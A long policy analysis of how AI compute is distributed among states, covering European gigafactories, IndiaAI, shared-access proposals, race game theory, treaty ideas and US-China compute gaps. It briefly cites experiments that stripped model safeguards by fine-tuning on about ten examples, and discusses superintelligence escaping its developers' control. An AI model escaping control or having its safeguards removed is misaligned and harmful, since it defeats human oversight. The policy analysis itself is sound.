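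Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the gigafactories would still use American chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure them. Operators must have a European software system running within four years of opening, but European chips are optional. The gigafactories would therefore protect Europe much better against losing access to a cloud service or a hosted model than against losing its supply of new chips.

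In June 2026 the Commission also proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) says the Act aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and sets criteria for judging whether a cloud service is safe from foreign control. Public bodies would use these criteria when buying cloud services, which could bring European providers more customers. In March, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had set 2030 as the date for tripling capacity (Virkkunen 2026), so the timetable has already loosened. The Act needs the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member states (European Parliament, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, 2026).

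India chose to subsidise the use of compute. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. The programme pays up to 40% of the computing bills of selected start-ups, researchers and public bodies, while private companies own the chips and compete to supply them. By late 2025 it offered about 38,000 GPUs of various kinds. If each were as fast as an H100, they would total 600 million TPP, about three-quarters of the cap that the American rule of January 2025 would have set for the whole country.

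### A CERN for AI

Some proposals would have states build frontier AI together. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose members contribute according to national income and have one vote each on its council. A CERN for AI could house more chips at one site than most of its members could afford separately, and a small member would have a formal say in how the laboratory used them. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, estimated that a European version would cost roughly €30–35 billion over its first three years.

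That is about the cost of all seven gigafactories. It would buy 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents at the gigafactories' average cost of around €50,000 each. No laboratory on this scale exists. The EU's RAISE, which began as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million, is also compared with CERN, but its purpose is to help scientists use AI.

The comparison with CERN is weakest on what to do with the results. CERN does no military work, and it publishes findings, such as measurements of the Higgs boson, that nobody can use to break into a power grid. A laboratory that trained something like Mythos would have to decide whether to publish the weights, give copies to its members, or keep the model on its own servers. If members got copies, each would have to trust all the others to guard them. If the laboratory kept the only copy, the host country could be tempted to seize it. The Baruch Plan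 of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority, faced similar problems of trust.

### Proposals from the UN and China

In September 2024 an advisory body to the UN secretary-general proposed a global fund for AI. Governments and companies would contribute money or computing power, which the fund would pass on to countries that lacked them. The body also proposed a network of centres to train officials and researchers. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres asked for $3 billion for the fund.

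The fund would be smaller than the €4 billion to €5 billion that EuroHPC JU estimates for a single gigafactory. At the gigafactories' average cost, it would buy 50,000 to 60,000 H100-equivalents. If 100 countries shared these equally, each would get 500 to 600, fewer than the American rule of November 2026 allows a foreign data centre to rent to Chinese companies without a licence. The fund could do more by paying for training, data in neglected languages, and time on other people's chips. Contributions would be voluntary, so donors could stop paying.

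China presents itself as the main supporter of access for poorer countries. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese-drafted resolution that encouraged international help with AI skills and infrastructure. A year later China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Neither included a commitment to a specific amount of compute or settled who would pay for it.

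Chinese companies have so far done more for access by releasing open-weight models. This also serves China's interests, since a country that builds its services on a Chinese model is less likely to buy an American one. But a state worried about being cut off may care more about having the weights on its own machines than about why the developer published them.

### Sharing the use or the proceeds

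Under benefit sharing, the leader lets others use its models or gives them part of the money it earns, but keeps the means of building new models. Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China something like this in return for safety rules. The leader decides who gets what, unless it signs an agreement limiting its discretion.

A fairly small share of American capacity would be a large contribution. The United States has about 12 million H100-equivalents, according to figures from Epoch AI and Stanford HAI. One per cent of that is over 120,000, more than a large gigafactory would have at full size. A leading state could provide this computing without shipping chips abroad. It could refuse requests for help with weapons or hacking, but it could also refuse a government it had quarrelled with. Japan, Britain and the EU each got access to models in 2026 through separate negotiations,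 so their experience is little evidence of how well a guaranteed share would work.

Irwin and colleagues propose sharing revenue through a "token tax", which each country would collect on the use of AI models within its borders. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and produces, and developers usually charge by the token. At a rate of 10%, a country whose residents spent $500 million a year on taxable AI services would collect $50 million, even if it owned no chips. The cloud company running the model would report the usage.

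The tax would exempt services sold between businesses, which would leave out much of the market. Irwin and colleagues also acknowledge that AI superpowers might block the tax and that open-weight models running on people's own computers would be hard to tax. Still, a poor country with few engineers to use computing time might prefer money for clinics or electricity.

### Open-weight models

The user of an open-weight model needs only enough hardware to run it, because the developer has already paid for training. A trillion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up 500 gigabytes, so it would just fit on one server with eight H100s, which together have 640 gigabytes of memory and about 126,000 TPP. That server could handle only a limited number of requests at once, but a ministry could own several. Many smaller models run on an ordinary computer. According to Gomes, Hugging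 Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025.

Open release also helps governments check AI systems. Governments can run as many tests as they like, inspect the model's internals, and keep the results from the developer. But this works only for models that developers choose to publish, and a country that relies on such models has no guarantee that anyone will publish the next one.

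### How far this is from equality

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre by computing capacity, would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

| Computing facility or programme | H100-equivalents | TPP | Compared with Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Europe's most powerful public AI machine | 24,000 | 0.4 billion | 2% |
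| IndiaAI Mission, late 2025 (counting each GPU as an H100) | 38,000 | 0.6 billion | 3% |
| One large gigafactory at opening | 40,000 | 0.6 billion | 3% |
| One large gigafactory at full size | 100,000 | 1.6 billion | 7% |
| All seven gigafactories at opening | 220,000 | 3.5 billion | 16% |
| All seven gigafactories at full size | 600,000 | 9.5 billion | 43% |
| Colossus 2 (projected for 2026) | 1,400,000 | 22 billion | 100% |

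The gigafactory figures are minimums, and the sites may well exceed them. The tender requires enough power for 930 megawatts of equipment across the seven sites, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. With chips as efficient as the Colossus 2 figures imply, the gigafactories could run more than twice the required computing on that power. But the EU won't pay extra for chips above the minimum, so private customers would have to.

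Even then, Europe would have only as much compute across seven sites as one American company has at a single site. A full-size gigafactory that only met the minimum would match Colossus 1, the largest data centre in September 2024, when it reached 100,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI). It could train useful models but would be poorly suited to competing at the frontier.

Equality per person is much further away. The United States has roughly one H100-equivalent for every 28 residents. To match that ratio, the EU, with 450 million people, would need about 16 million, nearly the whole world's current supply. India would need about three times the world's supply. These figures overstate the difference in what people can use, because American data centres also serve customers abroad. But the gap is so large that no public programme now under discussion could close it, even if everything went to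 plan.

A basic fallback costs far less. At €50,000 each, 1,000 H100-equivalents would cost about €50 million and could run around 125 copies of the trillion-parameter model described above. That might keep a small state's most important services running if it lost access to foreign compute, but it would do little for the country's researchers or for companies competing with American firms.

### Slow projects

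The gigafactories show how long a pooled project can take. The EU had expected to choose the sites by the end of 2025, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026), but the tender opened only in July 2026, with a deadline of 12 November. In early November EuroHPC JU confirmed a new deadline of 3 December for large sites and gave medium ones until 4 February 2027, so that governments could complete national budgets.

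The Commission expected four or five proposals in its first survey and received 77, Virkkunen told reporters. Turning these into binding bids has been harder. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that no bids had arrived. The original deadline was still three weeks away, though, and bidders on projects this large often wait until the last days. More worryingly, TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* reported that Deutsche Telekom was still wary of the economics.

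Winning consortia will have up to 18 months after signing their contracts to open their sites, so if they sign in mid-2027, some sites may not open until the end of 2028. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest data centre by computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold during the 18 months of construction alone.

India's programme shows that public access can come faster when a government pays for chips in data centres that companies already run. It reached 38,000 GPUs less than two years after approval. But India did not have to agree with other governments on sites, contributions and rules. A group of states could do the same by jointly renting computing power from existing providers, though they would have less protection against being cut off.

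### Access that someone can withdraw

A written right to use a foreign model offers little protection if the government that granted it can ignore it in a crisis. Supporters of shared access can reply that a state can reduce this risk by buying from several suppliers and keeping an open-weight model ready on its own chips. An agreement could also place a copy of a closed model in a secure data centre in the customer's country, so that the service would continue if the connection to the United States failed. The developer would then have to trust that country to protect the weights.

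Owning the hardware has risks too. A state that puts all its compute in one large building at home is harder to cut off by export order but easier to attack, and Clancy and Naugle mention Iran's use of drones to target data centres. The Finnish, Swedish and Baltic consortium that TelecomTV describes wants to spread its computing over four countries, which would reduce both problems but slow the links between the chips.

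### Spreading dangerous capabilities

The hardest problem is that access that helps a hospital can also help an attacker. Gomes accepts that the equalising potential of open-weight models and their security risks are inseparable. He cites experiments in which researchers broke down a model's safeguards by training it further on as few as ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. They did this to closed models as well as open ones. But the company running a closed model can notice what a customer is doing and stop it, while nobody can stop someone who has the weights.

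Gomes answers that refusing access doesn't remove the danger either, because people who can't get AI legally may use smuggled chips or unsupervised services. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At around $30,000 a chip, that is a little over 5,000 chips, or about 0.2% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute. There are certainly other smugglers, but this case only shows that some people evade the rules. It doesn't show that the rules are useless. Gomes's argument works better for ordinary users, who would probably choose a cheap, supervised service if they had one.

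He therefore prefers supervised access to either full openness or refusal. Governments could subsidise computing in data centres that check their customers and watch for misuse, as the EU plans to do. Supervision conflicts with guaranteed access, however, because a system that can exclude a criminal can also exclude a government. A treaty could narrow the grounds for exclusion and let an outside body hear appeals, but someone would still have to judge whether a government that wanted the model for policing would use it for repression.

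Phased release is another way to limit the danger. A developer could give a new model first to testing bodies in several countries, then to organisations that defend important software, and then to the public through its own servers. It would publish the weights last, once tests showed little remaining risk or defenders had repaired the flaws the model could exploit. Project Glasswing followed the early steps of this sequence for hacking, and its partners found flaws faster than anyone could repair them, so the safe interval before wider release might be long.

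For countries outside the leading group, phased release is an improvement only if the conditions for each step are public and the leader can't add new ones later. Otherwise these countries could simply end up waiting, as ENISA did for five months in 2026. Gomes suggests an international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's. Such a body could judge whether the conditions had been met, but it would need a method, accepted by states, for inspecting chips and models. A mistake at the last step would be permanent, which is a reason to publish only models whose abilities defenders have had time to study.

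## The case against any state gaining a decisive lead

Sharing computing power more widely would help poorer states, but it wouldn't stop one of the strongest states from gaining a decisive lead. Some researchers think the worst outcome would be a lead so large that rivals could not tolerate it, even if the leading state were a democracy. Rivals have to worry about what that state could do to them, and its good intentions may not last beyond the next election.

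### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) presents the best-known version of this argument. For the sake of argument, it accepts two beliefs held by supporters of a race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and act rationally to protect themselves. The paper argues that if both are true, a state that races risks war before it builds superintelligence and loss of control over the system afterward. The few people in charge of the system could also escape democratic checks at home, which would defeat the purpose of racing to protect democracy.

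The argument applies only to a fairly extreme kind of race. For an advantage to be decisive, AI would have to improve military power very suddenly, since otherwise rivals could use their own projects to keep up. It would also have to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state can seek a general technological lead without seeking a decisive one. Their argument therefore applies much more strongly to Aschenbrenner's plan than to Anthropic's, whose goal is only a lead of 12 to 24 months. But China may not be able to tell the two plans apart, because both involve the same chips in the same data centres.

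### Whether a race would lead to war

If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong reason to stop an American project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger: China might not understand what was at stake, the project might stay secret, or China might believe it could win the race itself. The first possibility contradicts the assumption that states are well informed, and a project of this size would be very hard to hide.

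In 2026 China could still hope to win the AI race, since its best models were only months behind America's. A two-year American lead would give American developers time to be careful, but it would also remove much of that hope, which could give China more reason to attack.

It is less clear that China would attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq, unlike the United States, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Katzke and Futerman answer that an attacker might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories. It would still have to guess when to strike, since attacking too early would risk a war over an ordinary commercial project, and it could no longer win if it waited too long. Their assumptions show that a race makes war more likely, but not that war is probable.

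### Losing control

A system able to defeat the armed forces of a superpower could also defeat those of the state that built it. This shows how bad it would be for a state to lose control of the system, but Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely that is. A government that put the chance at one in ten thousand might accept the risk.

They argue more convincingly that a decisive advantage requires AI to improve extremely fast, which leaves little time to test each version before the next arrives. Aschenbrenner's proposed pause would help only if the leader recognised the dangerous moment in advance, and every month of it would shorten the lead by a month.

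Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather that nobody raced but will race if it expects others to. Reassurance can end such a dilemma, but it would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where a state would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one, which puts less effort into reducing risk. They choose once, at the same time, and exactly one of them gets AGI first.

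The first mover receives a payoff of A, and the other country receives B from adopting the technology later. If both countries choose the same strategy, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which accounts for disasters such as misuse, loss of control and war.

When its rival is cautious, a country that accelerates raises its own chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It gains from doing so if:

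(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If a country's rival is already accelerating, both countries will suffer the loss c whatever the country does, so it does better to accelerate too. If the condition holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each accelerates regardless of what the other does and both end up worse off by c than if both had been cautious. If c is larger than the left-hand side of the condition, mutual caution is also stable, but the countries have to coordinate to reach it.

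Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The extra chance of being first is then worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table gives each country's expected payoff for a small and a large c.

| Choices | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 66 for the accelerating country, 34 for the cautious one | 46 for the accelerating country, 14 for the cautious one |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

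When c is 10, a country gains 6 by racing against a cautious rival. When c is 30, it loses 14 by doing so. But even then, a country that expects its rival to race gets 30 by racing and only 14 by being cautious. Caution is therefore the better choice only if the country thinks there is more than a 53% chance (16 ÷ 30) that its rival will be cautious too.

Supporters and opponents of a race disagree about how large c is, and the model can't determine that. It does raise a difficulty for Katzke and Futerman's argument. If the loser can expect to be dominated, B is much lower than 20. RAND assumes that B is positive, but the same calculation works if it is −100. The extra chance of being first is then worth 40, which is more than the larger value of c, so the countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Belief in a decisive advantage makes a race more dangerous, but it also makes losing worse.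 Katzke and Futerman's argument requires the danger to grow by more than the prize does. Whether it does depends partly on the probability of losing control, which they leave open.

Sharing, by contrast, weakens the incentive to accelerate. If the winner could credibly promise to share enough to raise B from 20 to 60, the extra chance of being first would be worth only 8, and neither country would want to accelerate first even when c was 10.

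The model also gives both countries equal chances, which fits the United States and China poorly. Suppose instead that the leader has an 80% chance of winning when both make the same choice. Accelerating alone might raise this to 90%, which is worth 8, less than a c of 10. If the follower accelerated alone, its chance might rise from 20% to 40%, which is worth 16. The follower would then start the race, and the leader would join to protect its position.

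### When repeated choices make caution stable

AGI may take years to arrive, and governments can change their policies in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a version with many rounds, in which p is the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Until it does, each country earns a smaller payoff per round: C if both are cautious, D if both accelerate, and F if it accelerates alone. Both countries start out cautious, but if either accelerates, both do so from then on. Caution is stable if:

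c + [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

The left-hand side is what a country loses by breaking the arrangement, and the right-hand side is what it gains in the round when it does so. Suppose that in the earlier example, where c is 10, C is 5, D is 3 and F is 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country that breaks the arrangement loses 28 and gains 4.3, so caution lasts. At 90%, it loses about 10.2 and gains 14.7, so caution breaks down.

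Two countries that would race in the single-round game can hold back while AGI seems far away. This is a reason to negotiate early, whereas Aschenbrenner would wait until the United States was clearly winning. But the result depends on C being larger than D, which is doubtful if faster development brings in more money and useful products along the way. Each country also has to notice when the other cheats, which requires some way of monitoring compute.

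### Threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argue that states can deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. This requires very little trust. A rival might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs. If those failed, it could attack power supplies or the data centres themselves. The three authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think something like it already exists because large data centres are easy to find and damage.

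In RAND's terms, the threat of attack makes acceleration less rewarding, since a country that speeds up may never finish. The main objection is that nobody knows what should trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and the decisive step could be a better algorithm running on chips a company already owns. Supporters reply that governments can announce which projects they would attack and what warnings they would give. They could also build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them. These measures would require much of the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary, and they would help more with a giant training run than with a secret algorithm.

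Deterrence between states also does little about a system that escapes its developers. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### A halt or a cap on compute

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, have proposed a treaty to stop the race. Their 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require supervision of those between 10^22 and 10^24. Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be kept in monitored facilities. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations,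 so nobody could quickly exceed that limit with a cluster small enough to avoid monitoring.

A fixed cap gets looser as methods improve. At the rate of improvement that Egan cites, the same allowance would go 64 times as far after four years. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research, which is much harder to police than a data centre.

The main objection is that a state that cheated while others obeyed might get the lead the treaty was meant to prevent. MIRI's researchers can answer that a low cap keeps every state far from superintelligence, so a cheating state would need a large, long project, which others could catch before it finished.

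Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about enforcement, because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy. That now looks doubtful, because the strongest models of 2026 came from companies that sell AI to banks and software firms, and they run on the same kinds of chips as other models. A halt would have to stop some very profitable commercial work.

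Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. President Trump said the same month that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

### Agreeing on a slower pace

An open letter in July 2026 and Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slowing development without halting it. Amodei wants outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast they advance, and eventually cooperation between governments. Slowing down requires less trust than halting because everyone keeps developing, and a country that suspects cheating can speed up again without rebuilding its industry.

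A slower pace is hard to define, however. Governments can count chips and training operations, but two companies that train equally large models may improve at quite different rates. An agreed pace may also suit the leader best. Amodei would keep the chip controls on China, so Chinese companies would be slowing down when they are already behind. Supporters can reply that slower progress at the frontier gives followers time to catch up and everyone time to test their systems. For someone who fears any state gaining a decisive lead, this is a good reply only if the gap shrinks.

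American companies have agreed to some checks on themselves, but not to a limit on how fast they develop AI. On 3 December the White House set deadlines for its accord with six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They are to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and adopt minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports.

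### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and China have started talking about AI, but not about limiting any state's lead. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls. China's Commerce Ministry calls this round of trade talks the first AI dialogue, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

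After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where China writes "AI". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the governments haven't publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

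Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. In 2024 Xi and President Biden made a narrower pledge that humans would decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

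Even a clear and enforceable version of the Shenzhen understanding would not address Katzke and Futerman's fear, because a human commander could use a decisive advantage as ruthlessly as a machine. Bessent said that the understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The incident channel might prevent a war by stopping one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. In RAND's model, though, states are more tempted to race when racing becomes safer but no less rewarding.

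The talks could still bring the two countries closer to agreed pacing. In *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent says he expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri goes further in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggesting that they discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If both countries required the same tests, neither would lose ground by waiting for the results. The governments had set the next session for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it settled anything. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

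## How far a computing gap becomes a capability gap

By most counts the United States has five to twelve times as much AI compute as China, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. A large difference in compute can produce a short delay even if compute matters a great deal, so these gaps alone don't show that chips matter less than Washington thinks, as some people conclude they do. Both gaps are also hard to measure.

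### The size of the computing gap

Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. This matches the projection in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which he wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. He multiplied each company's announced chip performance by the number of chips he expected it to make. The 4% is his high case, which assumes that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026, twice his median estimate, while Nvidia makes 6.75 million. His median case starts below 3% and falls to 1% by 2027.

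A newer estimate from Epoch AI suggests that McGuire's high case, which he called very aggressive, was not far off. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, matching McGuire's high figure, and will make 1.5 million in 2026, halfway between his two cases. It based these estimates mainly on memory supplies. A leading AI chip needs stacks of fast memory beside its processor, and Huawei has to get these from Chinese suppliers, old stockpiles or smugglers. Epoch AI puts 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's output is again just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of the uncertainty range.

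The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a more optimistic estimate for Huawei, calculating that the Chinese foundry SMIC could make tens of millions of dies (the bare pieces of silicon) a year if it gave Huawei all its advanced capacity. But each die needs memory before Huawei can sell it. McGuire cites another SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could get up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips.

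The 4% compares one year's output from two companies. China also has imported and smuggled chips, chips from other Chinese designers, and computing power rented abroad, while American companies also use chips designed by Google and Amazon. Anthropic's other figure, 11 to 1, is meant to cover all of this. Anthropic attributes it to "one study" and says only that it applies if the United States tightens its restrictions, so it is a conditional forecast.

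It is close to the current ratio, though, which Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) estimate in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. The Institute for Progress (IFP) gets much higher figures because it counts only compute made in 2026 and assumes that no chips reach China from abroad. If the United States allowed unlimited sales of H200s, IFP's ratio would fall to between 1.2 to 1 and 6.7 to 1.

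The lowest estimate of the current gap counts the compute China rents as well as what it owns. ChinaTalk's April total for China, 2.8 million H100-equivalents, includes about a million that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk puts the world total at 20 million. If the United States has 72% of that, it has about five times as much as China.

| Estimate | US side to Chinese side | What it compares |
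|---|---|---|
| IFP | 21 to 49 | Compute made in 2026, with no exports to China or smuggling |
| McGuire, high case | 25 | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 |
| Epoch AI | 26 | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 |
| Phillips-Robins and Tan | 9 to 12 | All AI compute, April 2026 |
| Anthropic's unnamed study | 11 | Future access to compute under tighter US restrictions |
| Epoch AI | 7 | Chips supplied since 2022, by country |
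| ChinaTalk's total for China, with Epoch AI's US share | 5 | Chips in the United States against all compute China owns or rents |

Rented chips should count when comparing models, since a company can train on them as well as on its own. Their number is also the least certain part of the comparison. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and the upper end would erase most of the gap. The uncertainty would matter under a proposal by Representative John Moolenaar, described by Phillips-Robins and Tan, to allow chip sales to China only while the American advantage is at least 10 to 1. Sales would have to stop at once by ChinaTalk's count but could continue by some of the other counts.

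### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months. Britain's AI Security Institute puts two Chinese models four to seven months behind on hacking tasks. In testimony for an April 2026 House committee hearing, Kyle Chan put the Chinese lag at "several months or more", similar to Anthropic's estimate.

Researchers usually measure a lag by taking the follower's score and finding when the leader first released a model that did as well. If a Chinese model released in October gets the score that an American model got in April, the lag is six months. The lag then grows by a month every month until the follower's next release, so the result depends partly on when it is measured. Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones. Anthropic reports that Chinese developers are starting to keep their best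 models closed. If so, the lag of open models could overstate China's lag.

A gap in scores is harder to interpret than a gap in months. The Next Web (2026) reports that in March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, while the best Chinese model had 1,464. Arena points aren't percentages, though the article calls this a lead of under three percentage points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. That is a small difference, but many Arena questions are everyday ones that a somewhat weaker model can also answer well.

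Benchmarks may understate the American lead for several reasons. Developers can train on published questions or similar ones, which raises scores more than ability. Once a test becomes too easy, the best models all score near the maximum and look alike. The comparison may also omit the leader's newest models, because developers sometimes hold them back. If an American company holds back a model for three months, a lag measured from release dates is three months too short.

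General benchmarks also miss some things that favour China. Chan says Chinese companies and officials care more than American ones about making models cheap to run, putting them to use and building them into machines. He attributes this partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to shortages of compute and capital.

### Why the delay can be short

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. Suppose a follower has 1/R of the leader's compute, and the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, the follower's compute goes g^t times as far. It can match the leader's present model when g^t equals R, so:

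t = ln R ÷ ln g

Egan cites research in which the compute requirement halves every eight months, which gives a g of about 2.8. At that rate, making up an elevenfold shortfall takes about three and a half halvings, or 28 months.

The V3 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek provides a rough check on this rate. In late 2024 it matched GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier, at about a tenth of the training cost, according to IAPS. Training cost therefore fell about 3.7-fold per year. Part of the saving came from better Nvidia chips, so the improvement in algorithms was smaller and may have been close to Egan's figure.

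The table shows the delay in years for three values of R and g. The lowest g is Egan's, rounded up, and the other two are assumptions chosen to show how much the delay depends on g.

| Leader's advantage in compute (R) | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 11 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 25 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

If the shortfall is elevenfold, a lag of seven months requires a g of about 60, and a lag of four months requires more than 1,300. Egan's figure may be out of date, because developers have found new ways to improve models after their initial training, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for better algorithms alone to explain such short lags.

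The formula leaves out something that explains a good deal of the difference, which is that the follower keeps buying and renting chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If the follower's training compute grows by a factor of k each year, the delay becomes:

t = ln R ÷ (ln g + ln k)

With R at 11, g at 2.8 and k at 4.1, the follower needs just under a year to match the leader's present model. With R at 5, it needs about eight months, which is close to the lags researchers measure. Compute can therefore be very important even when the lag is short. If export controls limited the follower's compute growth to a doubling each year, closing an elevenfold gap would take nearly 17 months, which is within the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants.

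### Compute per model

Individual companies train models, so the ratio between two countries' total compute can be very different from the ratio between two training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Most American compute belonged to other companies or was used for other work, such as cloud services. A Chinese company could make up for some of China's shortage by using a larger share of its chips to train one model.

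Performing 10^26 operations would take only a small part of China's total computing power. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or 3% of ChinaTalk's total for China. If its chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, it could perform that many operations in about five weeks. It would probably take longer, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found Huawei's Ascend 910C only 60% as good as an H100.

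At the same growth rates as before, a Chinese developer that put half to a quarter as much compute into its best model as its American rival did would be only about four to seven months behind, even without copying anything. It is unclear whether Chinese developers use that much, because companies in both countries rarely publish such figures.

### Secrecy and the cost of finding better methods

The formula also assumes that the leader and the follower use equally good methods. If an American company finds a way to train with a third of the compute and keeps it secret, a follower with one-eleventh as many chips is in effect 33 times behind. At Egan's rate, this adds a little over a year to the delay the formula gives. The extra delay may be much shorter, because secrets leak when employees change jobs and when others study published models.

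Finding better methods also takes compute, since researchers have to run many experiments. John Villasenor thinks that scarcity makes them inventive. IAPS replies that if this were so, universities, which have the least compute, should be producing more of the advances, but they matter less and less. This is a fair point, although universities also lose researchers to companies that pay far more. Scarcity probably turns Chinese researchers towards efficiency, but that doesn't mean they make more progress overall than they would with more chips.

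### Distillation

A follower can also learn from the leader's model through distillation, which means training its own model on the leader's model's answers. This saves much of the work of producing good training data and finding out by experiment what a good answer looks like. Anthropic says Chinese companies have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this, and quotes a Chinese state-owned outlet calling distillation a "back door" that the country's developers depend on.

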